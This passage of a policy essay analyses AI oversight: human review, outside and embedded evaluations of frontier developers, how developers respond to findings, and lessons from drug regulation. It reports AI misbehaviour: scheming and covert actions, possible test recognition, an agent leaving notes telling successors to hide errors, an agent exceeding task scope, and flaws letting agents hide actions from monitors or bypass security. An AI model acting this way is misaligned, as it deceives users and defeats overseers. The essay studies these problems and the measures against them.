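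These replies are convincing accounts of how to do oversight well, but they don't justify a rule that only requires a person to review the output. Green is right to demand evidence in response to such a rule, and gathering it need not be expensive. A company could add 50 changes with known faults to the normal queue over a few months and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 40, the true rate is probably between about 66% and 90%, and the company can use that estimate as *d* in the calculation above. The 50 extra reviews would take 12.5 hours, plus the time to prepare the faults. If reviewers catch seven, which is about the rate in Anthropic's study, the company should not tell a regulator that human review makes the system safe.

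### Authority to stop, and someone to answer for it

Besides improving accuracy, a person can limit the damage by stopping an agent that malfunctions. If an agent that makes 200 changes evenly over an eight-hour day starts damaging records with every change, at a cost of $500 each, stopping it after an hour limits the damage to $12,500. Letting it run all day would cost $100,000. The person overseeing it doesn't need to be better than the agent at writing software, but she does need to notice the damage, be able to stop the agent without waiting for permission, and know that her employer won't punish her for a reasonable false alarm. One person on call may provide this protection at a much lower cost than six people reading every change.

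A person or company also has to explain any harm an agent causes and put it right, because the agent can't lose its job or pay compensation. Sterz and colleagues argue that someone with the power, knowledge and self-control that oversight requires is also morally responsible for the result. It is harder to blame a reviewer who lacks them. A single reviewer who had to check all 200 changes in eight hours would have less than two and a half minutes for each. If a faulty change got through, most of the responsibility would belong to the manager who set that workload.

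*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that failures are often outside the human's control and says the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat. Legislators could require a company to name the executive who decides how much review each kind of action gets, and to record reviewers' workload and the share of deliberately planted faults they catch. After an accident, investigators could then tell whether a reviewer had been careless or had no realistic chance of finding the fault.

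## Finding out whether evaluation changes what developers do

A developer can test a model, learn that it has a dangerous fault, and release it anyway. An evaluation prevents harm only if the evaluator finds a fault and reports it to someone who can fix it, that person fixes it, and somebody confirms that the fix works.

Some faults are lost at each step between testing and a working fix, and these losses multiply. Suppose a model has 100 serious faults (the figures are invented). An evaluator finds 60 and tells the engineers responsible about 50 of them. The engineers fix 25, and 20 of those fixes work. If a better test found 90 faults and the later steps succeeded at the same rates, there would be 30 working fixes. If the test stayed the same but the engineers fixed 45 of the 50 faults they heard about, there would be 36. A law that only requires more testing may therefore direct money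 to a step where it does less good.

A rule that requires only testing provides only information. That information can still be useful, for example if a hospital reads the results and chooses another supplier. It does much less for people who have no such choice, such as the customers of a power company that an AI agent attacks.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before a developer decides on a release. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of AI developers, describes a more modest role for outside assessors: checking the developer's tests, trying other methods, and supplying expertise or staff. An assessor could do all three well without the developer changing anything.

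### What became of 1,120 findings

The most direct evidence on how developers respond is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

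Casper and his colleagues classed 211 of these as adverse. To count as adverse, a finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' published safety frameworks. This last condition makes the results harder for developers to dismiss, because they had already said that such hazards matter. Of the adverse findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

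They then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the response publicly and say that it was responding to the finding. A general statement about taking safety seriously would not count, nor would an unannounced fix.

| Findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
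| Adverse | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Significant | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| Significant, with a qualifying public response | 25 | 14% of significant findings |
| Significant, without one | 154 | 86% of significant findings |
| Adverse, and taken up in policy | 40 | 19% of adverse findings |
| Adverse, and followed by binding action | 1 | 0.5% of adverse findings |

Governments did not make up for the companies' silence. Policymakers took up about a fifth of the adverse findings, but only one case led to a binding requirement for a company.

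In the invented example, the engineers fixed half of the 50 faults they heard about. If they had fixed only 14%, they would have fixed seven, and only five or six of those fixes would have worked. The test would still have found 60 faults and cost the same.

### What a missing public response means

A company that announces nothing may still have fixed the fault. Casper and his colleagues claim only that there is "limited public evidence" of consistent responses. To see how much this matters, let *r* be the share of significant findings that companies answered with a proportionate measure, and let *q* be the share of those measures that they both announced and credited to the evaluator. The study observed the product:

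*r* × *q* = 14%.

If companies announce and credit half of their responses, they responded to 28% of the findings, but if they announce and credit only a fifth, they responded to 70%. Nobody outside the companies knows this share, *q*, and companies have reasons to keep it low, because describing a repair in detail can help an attacker and admitting a fault can help someone who is suing.

Confidentiality may also have biased the sample towards faults that developers left alone. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 needed the company's approval to publish results from before the release, but not results from tests they ran independently on the released model. If a tester found a fault in an early version and OpenAI fixed it before launch, the tester could not reproduce it in the released model, so the success would stay private unless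 OpenAI agreed to publish it. A fault that OpenAI ignored would still be in the released model, where anyone could find and report it.

The study also leaves out developers' own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were internal. Developers may respond more readily to their own staff, who know the system and can talk directly to the engineers responsible.

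Other errors would make the 14% too high. A company can credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, and an announced safeguard may fail. The count also depends on judgement about which responses were proportionate. Reclassifying 18 of the 179 findings would move the result by ten percentage points.

The study is strong evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer has dealt with a serious fault, but much weaker evidence that developers ignore most serious faults. Being unable to tell is already a serious problem for a regulator, because an unconfirmed repair is another performance claim that nobody has checked.

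Researchers could narrow the range by choosing 50 of the 154 unanswered findings at random and repeating the original tests on the developers' current models. If 35 of the 50 faults were gone, the share gone among all 154 would probably be between about 55% and 82%, and the claim that developers ignore outside findings would look much weaker. Some faults disappear because a newer model replaces the old one, so researchers would also need the dates of the changes to judge whether the reports had prompted them.

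### Faults that developers acted on

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) is a published case that covers the whole cycle. It describes joint work with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Scheming means pretending to follow the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, and found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

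OpenAI then trained versions of its models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. Across a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Even here the confirmation is incomplete, because a few serious failures remained and OpenAI warns that the retrained models may have become better at recognising tests. If the retrained o3 recognised nine tests in ten and behaved perfectly in all of those, its rate in the remaining tests would be 4%. That is ten times the measured rate, though still less than a third of the original 13%.

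Government institutes have tested models before release for several years. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British AI Security Institute has been building its evaluation team since November 2023. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the British and American institutes and with private evaluators, including METR and Apollo. It gave outside assessors early versions of o3 and the launch candidates. British and American government testers also worked on the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch.

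Testing at this stage can lead a developer to change a model before it hurts anyone. An assessor with access to both an early and a final version can also confirm repairs easily by running the same test on each. If the early version fails and the final one passes, the developer has changed something that matters. OpenAI told the survey that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Readers who want to know what changed learn little from a list of who tested a model, so a law could require developers to publish the results for both versions.

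The government's suspension of Fable 5 in June led Anthropic to add a filter. OpenAI has acted on its own tests without such an order. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new agent it had planned to release in October 2026, because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. A test result changed the decision to release, the most commercially important one a developer makes about a model, which supports the critics' view that developers have their own reasons to be careful.

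It is only one decision, though, and OpenAI made it after a summer of embarrassing incidents. Cases like this are also easier to see than their opposite, because if a developer released a model despite a bad internal result, outsiders might never learn of the result. Shelving a model protects customers, but the company's own use of it can still be dangerous. The breach of Hugging Face began with a model that OpenAI had not released.

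### Two researchers inside OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine how the developer monitors its own agents, which an outside tester who only sends requests to a model cannot do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) defines the arrangement as "employee-like access" to systems, staff and documentation, usually in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026.

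METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, tried a deeper version at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to the news site CNA, each sent one researcher, and the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had somebody accompany them on site, and the devices it gave them never left the premises.

The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all their users' permissions. These faults were in the software around the models, so an ordinary test of a model's answers would probably have missed them.

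If both researchers worked full time for the three weeks, their time cost about $36,000 (240 hours at the $150 an hour used earlier). That excludes OpenAI staff time, but it is a small cost for finding a gap in how a frontier developer monitors its agents.

In the pilot, OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. Checking the patches should take little work compared with finding the vulnerabilities. An evaluator can repeat the original method and then try variations, since a patch may block one route and leave a similar one open.

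It is also hard to say how much of the improvement the pilot caused. METR and Redwood assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. OpenAI said the findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system". It might have fixed some of the weaknesses without the pilot, but perhaps later.

The public learned little of this directly. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators expect more openness in future.

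### The assessments agreed in November

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord. ITPro reports that California sued the company in the same week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. Because these pressures coincided, nobody can say which of them led OpenAI to start the programme.

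Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team of known size, six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. There is some basis for this worry, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had earlier found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors from users.

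Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives OpenAI's terms for METR and Goodfire, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) covers the limits on each assessor.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Main limit | Source |
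|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Selected models, code, data and training records | Can speak only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised | UA.News |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Mowshowitz |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed | Mother Jones |
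| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, with their written reasoning | Cannot publish results about internal-only models | Transluce |

METR may choose its own priorities within the run it examines. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's role is the least like an outside check. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the help. Goodfire's findings could well lead to repairs, because they go straight to the people who train the models, but the public has less reason to treat them as independent confirmation.

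Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, devices and workspace. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also gets the complete findings, so people with authority over the company will see what the public version leaves out.

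Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

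These rights improve on the terms of the summer pilot because they help readers judge a clean result. If Apollo reports that it found no subversion but that OpenAI withheld the records of half the training runs it asked about, a reader can give the result less weight.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of the restrictions. Developers use their newest systems internally first, often with fewer safeguards. If Transluce found a fault in one of these systems, the public would not learn about it unless a released model had the same fault.

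### Short of what OpenAI promised

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter someone with bad news.

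Tomek Korbak, one of the safety staff OpenAI dismissed, had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak with more employees and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says assessors will get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

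OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised, as the critics say, but the assessments still have some value. Two researchers with limited access found several serious flaws in three weeks. However, an assessor who can examine only agreed claims, models and periods will mostly find flaws where the developer expected someone to look. Unexpected flaws are more likely to turn up in chance messages and casual conversations.

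Too little time can limit an assessor as much as too little access. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the breach had six days on site, Mother Jones reports. That is at most 18 working days between them, whereas Apollo's six people will have about 500 over four months if they work full time. The OpenAI investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

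CNA reports that developers fear evaluators working inside their companies could carry proprietary information to rivals. This fear is reasonable, because evaluators change employers and might be able to explain in a short conversation a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an outsider sometimes cannot fully repeat a test without seeing techniques or infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share.

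OpenAI's protocols already include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, and OpenAI vets Transluce's staff before they start. Given these precautions, the need for secrecy better justifies redacting a public report than withholding evidence from a vetted assessor. The assessor can still press OpenAI to repair a fault that it redacts from the report, but may never find the fault if OpenAI withholds the underlying records.

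### Requiring an answer

OpenAI could end or narrow all these arrangements, because no law requires them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that outside evaluation happens when a frontier company agrees to it or pays for it, so the company controls the terms. A legal right of access would help evaluators find faults, but getting developers to fix them would take a further legal duty.

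Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently. A legislator could apply this by requiring developers to tell the regulator, within 30 days of each significant finding, whether they had fixed the fault, restricted the model or rejected the finding, and why. The evaluator would then repeat the test and send the regulator the result.

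Suppose answering and retesting take 16 hours for each of the 50 reports in the invented example, for a total of 800 hours, or $120,000. If the duty raised the number of working fixes from 20 to 36, each additional fix would cost $7,500, plus the cost of the repair itself. This looks like a good bargain for faults serious enough to expose a company's network or disable its monitoring. The case depends on the duty changing how many faults developers fix, which a regulator could check by comparing repair rates before and after the duty took effect.

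The rule needs a deadline for publication too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible because publishing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. But without a fixed limit, a developer could delay publication by delaying the fix. A limit of 60 or 90 days, which only the regulator could extend, would give the developer time to fix the problem and a reason to do so promptly.

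Auditors could check the record afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends auditing the whole organisation, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, not just a single system. An auditor could choose ten past findings at random and ask to see the repair and the retest for each.

Requiring developers to respond to every significant finding also gives them a reason to invite fewer evaluators or give them less time, because fewer findings mean less work. Nothing prevents this when access is voluntary, so the requirement works best alongside a legal minimum of access. Evaluators might also exaggerate small problems to force a response, so the rule should define a significant finding in advance, as Casper and his colleagues did.

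## Estimating the harm that approval rules prevent

When a developer fixes a fault before release, its records don't show whether the fix prevented a disaster or whether nobody would ever have run into the fault. To estimate how much harm a rule prevents, researchers have to compare what happened under the rule with what would probably have happened without it.

Medicine has the longest history of estimating the harm that approval rules prevent, and the results are mixed. The rules kept thalidomide off the American market, but some economists think they have also kept many useful drugs from patients.

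### How to estimate something that did not happen

The simplest method compares harm before and after a rule takes effect. It can mislead when something else changes at the same time, and a new rule often changes how many incidents are reported. Suppose a state has 100 AI incidents a year, of which 40 are recorded. A new law cuts incidents to 70 and makes companies report a larger share of them, so 56 are recorded. Recorded incidents rise by 40% even though actual incidents have fallen by 30%.

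Researchers can correct for some of the other changes that affect incident counts by comparing the results with those for a place or product the rule doesn't cover. If incidents rise from 40 to 60 where the rule applies and from 40 to 90 where it doesn't, the rule seems to have prevented 30 incidents. From a before-and-after comparison alone, it would seem to have caused 20. The correction works only if incidents are recorded the same way in both cases and would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

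*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page by critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compares drug approvals before and after a 1962 law, and the United States with other countries. It also compares drugs' approved uses with "off-label" uses, which doctors may prescribe without FDA approval. The critics conclude that the agency does more harm than good. The off-label comparison is clever because the same drug can appear on both sides. But the FDA has already checked each of those drugs for at least one use, so the comparison can show what the agency adds by approving further uses, not what would happen if nobody checked new drugs.

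Researchers can also model the mistakes a regulator makes, such as approving a harmful or useless product, or rejecting or delaying a good one. They estimate how often each mistake happens and how much damage it does, then look for the rule with the lowest total damage. This method needs no comparison group, but the result depends heavily on the damage they assume.

### Thalidomide and the law it inspired

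Thalidomide caused deformities in babies whose mothers took it while pregnant. It reached patients in Europe, but the FDA kept it off the American market. The law then gave the agency up to 180 days to refuse a new drug if the company had not adequately shown that it was safe.

To estimate how much harm the refusal prevented, a researcher could take the rate of affected births in a country that sold the drug and apply it to American births. At a made-up rate of one in 2,000, four million births a year would include 2,000 affected babies. The estimate also depends on how long sales would have lasted. If reports from abroad would have ended them after six months, the refusal prevented about 1,000 cases.

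The thalidomide episode is strong evidence for checking safety before sale, but weaker evidence for the law that followed. The existing law had already kept the drug off the American market. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962, after hearings that had begun in 1959 and had mostly concerned high prices and exaggerated claims. The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the 180-day limit on FDA review, and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. Some American doctors had received thalidomide for experiments, and only the control over trials addressed that gap.

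The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness, since it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach. A disaster may show that a rule is needed, but legislators still have to check whether each proposed duty addresses what went wrong.

### What the 1962 law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of the law's effects in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

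The size of the fall depends on the starting point. The number of new drugs a year peaked at 63 in 1959 and had dropped to 27 just before the law passed, so the later average is 74% below the peak but only 40% below the low point. Peltzman therefore used the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed to model how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

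He checked this against Britain. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971, a relative fall of 54%. He thought this comparison understated the law's effect, because British companies with large American sales may also have dropped drugs that were too expensive to get approved in the United States.

To test whether having fewer new drugs was a loss, Peltzman estimated their consumer surplus, meaning what they were worth to buyers beyond the price paid. Each year's new drugs provided a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million a year afterwards. He assumed that this loss of $42 million a year would continue indefinitely and, using a discount rate of 10%, valued it at $420 million, or about 8% of annual drug sales. After allowing for the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective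 drugs, he concluded that the law was equivalent to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

His estimate has several weaknesses:

- The model rests on only 15 years of data. Thalidomide may also have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever Congress did. The British comparison partly answers this, since the scare was at least as great in Europe.
- The surplus calculation starts from what doctors chose to prescribe, although the law's supporters thought that companies were misleading doctors. Peltzman allowed for this and reported that expert ratings of the drugs led to the same conclusion.
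- The $420 million falls to $210 million at a discount rate of 20%, which might be more realistic if better drugs soon replace most new ones.
- The article leaves out the law's effects on drug safety, which Peltzman treated in a separate study. It therefore cannot show on its own whether the law did more harm than good.

The estimate was controversial from the start. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal. A 1977 essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes an "exceedingly chilly reception" in policy circles for attempts to work out whether the FDA approves or rejects drugs too readily.

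The fall in new drugs is convincing because the model and the British comparison give roughly similar estimates of its size. The dollar figure is much less certain. Legislators can learn from Peltzman to count the products that never appear, because when a company abandons a drug early, the patients it could have helped don't know what they missed.

More recent evidence comes from cases where the government relaxed its rules. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that after the United States lowered barriers to generic drugs in 2017, more companies began making them and prices fell. Cheaper generics weaken the incentive to invent new drugs, but the gain to consumers outweighed this effect. The paper also finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. That is a good argument for speed during a pandemic, when each month of delay is unusually harmful, but not for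 approving every product as quickly.

### Why the best threshold depends on the disease

A drug trial can make a useless drug look effective by chance. The usual standard limits this risk to 2.5%, whatever the disease. A stricter standard lets through fewer useless drugs but, unless the trial also gets larger, rejects more useful ones.

Suppose companies test 100 useful drugs and 100 useless ones that have side effects. The trials are large enough for 80% of the useful drugs to meet the usual standard for approval. The table shows what happens if the regulator changes the standard but not the size of the trials. In the "damage" columns, each mistake of the less serious kind counts as one point.

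| Accepted risk of approving a useless drug | Useless drugs approved | Useful drugs approved | Damage if rejecting a useful drug is 3 times as bad | Damage if approving a useless drug is 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 1.25 | 71 | 88 | 41 |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 80 | 63 | 45 |
| 25% | 25 | 98 | 30 | 252 |

If patients will die without a new treatment, rejecting a useful drug may well be the worse mistake, and the loosest of the three standards does the least harm. The strictest is best when the disease is mild and the side effects are serious. The usual 2.5% standard is not the best choice in either case.

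Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, made this calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases, using US data on the burden of each disease. For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. They conclude that the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others.

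In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) include in their count of damage the harm to the health of people who receive an ineffective treatment, both during the trial and after it. The best trial size also depends on how many patients the decision will affect, so a drug for 100,000 people needs a larger trial than a drug for 10,000.

These thresholds depend on the weights. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that a patient dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a company whose shareholders would pay for the lawsuits. The method does not determine whose view should count, but it requires the regulator to state its weights openly. The FDA has been slow to move away from a fixed error rate. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the first approach in the agency's recent draft guidance still calibrates trials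 to the risk of approving a useless drug.

For AI, the same reasoning supports different standards for different abilities. A regulator could accept many false alarms when testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but few when testing whether it gives poor grammar advice.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices are closer to the systems that AI laws cover. Nearly all of those on the American market came through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, under which a manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not have to run a trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports how few of the cleared devices were tested for their effect on patients.

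Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 such products. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020. One would expect this result if validation prevents faulty devices from reaching patients. But validation was not assigned at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

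Whether a company was publicly traded had an even stronger association with recalls than validation did. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall and accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also sell more units and have better systems for collecting complaints, in which case they would find more faults in equally good products. The researchers relied on public summaries, so they may have missed validation that manufacturers did not report.

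In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Without a clinical performance study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
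| Software alone | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but hardware made a larger difference. A scanner can overheat or break as well as run faulty software. If scanner manufacturers also publish fewer studies, broken parts caused some of the recalls that seem to come from missing studies.

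When Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other differences, most of the gap disappeared. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information was missing. The intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely.

This lowers the estimate of how many recalls a requirement for clinical studies could prevent. Manufacturers recalled 30 of the 398 devices with no reported study. If studies had cut these devices' recall rate to 2.6%, there would have been about 20 fewer recalls. With the adjusted figures, the reduction is only about eight, and the uncertainty range includes zero.

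Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. Some concern minor faults, and a recall often prevents further injuries, so a country that monitors devices closely may have more recalls and fewer injured patients. A product can perform badly and stay in use, as Epic's first sepsis alarm did.

Simple comparisons of recall rates between review pathways can mislead. High-risk devices go through premarket approval, which is stricter than 510(k). Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that 35.2% of 193 such devices had serious recalls, a far higher rate than for AI devices. Regulators review these devices strictly because they are dangerous, and many of them keep patients alive, so the higher rate is not evidence that strict review causes recalls.

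In the same study, serious recalls were more common among devices for which the FDA had required further studies after approval (40.0%) than among the others (22.6%). The FDA had probably required those studies because it was already worried about the devices. AI regulators will face the same problem when they assess their own work, because the models they test most thoroughly will tend to be the most dangerous ones.

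The study found some sign that better trials help. Manufacturers issued recalls in the FDA's most serious class for 6.3% of devices tested against a simultaneous control group, compared with 33.3% of those tested without any controls. But it found no consistent link overall between the evidence before approval and serious recalls. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials typically followed patients for six to nine months. Testing before release cannot detect a fault that takes years to appear, so a rule that requires testing also needs a way to collect reports afterwards.

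### Evidence from outside medicine

The laws on frontier models are too new to have a useful record for estimating how much harm they have prevented. Comparing states would not help much either, because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. If California's law made a model safer, people in Texas would benefit too, and the two states' incident rates would show no difference.

Self-driving cars are easier to study because crashes are visible and companies can count the miles their cars drive, but a regulator that suspends a company's permit still has to consider how people will travel instead. Suppose a fleet would drive five million miles next year and have two injury crashes per million miles. A suspension would prevent ten crashes. But if people made the same journeys in ordinary cars that have three injury crashes per million miles, they would have 15, so the suspension would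 lead to five more crashes overall. If the two rates were reversed, it would prevent five.

Reporting rules can supply these figures if they require companies to report miles driven as well as crashes. A comparison between states would also have to allow for differences in roads, weather and what counts as a reportable crash. Cruise's loss of its licence does not by itself show how many crashes the regulator prevented.

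Historical examples can fill some of the gap. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested, draw lessons from several industries:

- **Tobacco.** Companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly emphasised doubt. The first American warning label came in 1966, more than a decade after strong evidence had emerged. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosure is not enough unless someone independent verifies it.
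- **Energy.** Oil companies modelled global warming accurately but called it uncertain in public. Independent assessment could have given governments the evidence earlier.
- **The internet.** In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Its designers had built the network for a small, trusted community, and later users inherited its weaknesses.
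- **Pesticides and building codes.** Farming and construction have continued under detailed rules. Pesticide regulators also grant emergency exemptions so that the rules do not disrupt essential crops.
- **Seat belts.** The US government required them in new cars from 1968, over the industry's opposition. Its road safety agency estimates that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades.

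The tobacco and energy cases are a good argument for independent checks because they show companies hiding known dangers, but they do not show how much harm a particular rule would have prevented. The seat belt figure comes closest to measuring this, but it counts everyone saved by a belt, including people who would have worn one without a law. If half of those saved would have worn one anyway, the legal requirements saved about 4,450 lives a year.

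A list of industries that hid dangers or adapted well to regulation will make rules look better than a list that includes the new drugs that, by Peltzman's estimate, regulation kept off the market. Bommasani and colleagues say that no two cases are entirely parallel and that AI companies may have different motives from tobacco companies. They add that a country can regulate pesticides or buildings within its borders more easily than software, and that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

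### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Drug approval works as well as it does partly because a drug has a defined use, a stable composition and measurable outcomes. A blood pressure tablet will contain the same chemical next year, and doctors can measure whether it lowers blood pressure. A general-purpose model, by contrast, may write letters for one customer and search for software flaws for another. Its developer updates it, customers connect it to new tools, and the people it harms may never learn that a model was involved.

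The drug evidence is most relevant to AI systems with one clear task, such as reading mammograms, because a regulator can test such a system on real cases, approve a specific version for a specific use and count its mistakes afterwards. Approving a general-purpose model provides less assurance because nobody can test all its uses in advance.

Blocking an AI model also differs from the FDA rejecting a drug because an attacker may switch to another model, while a patient may have no other treatment. If 80% of attackers could do the same damage with a different model, blocking the first would prevent only a fifth of the damage it seems to prevent. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend that legislators focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what existing technology already makes possible.

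The harm a rule prevents is hardest to estimate when disasters are rare. Suppose a catastrophe would happen about once every ten years without a rule, and the rule halves that rate. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 37% without the rule and 61% with it. Someone who initially thought the rule was equally likely to work this well or have no effect would be only 62% confident that it works after ten safe years. Waiting for enough data to settle the question would mean accepting many years of danger.

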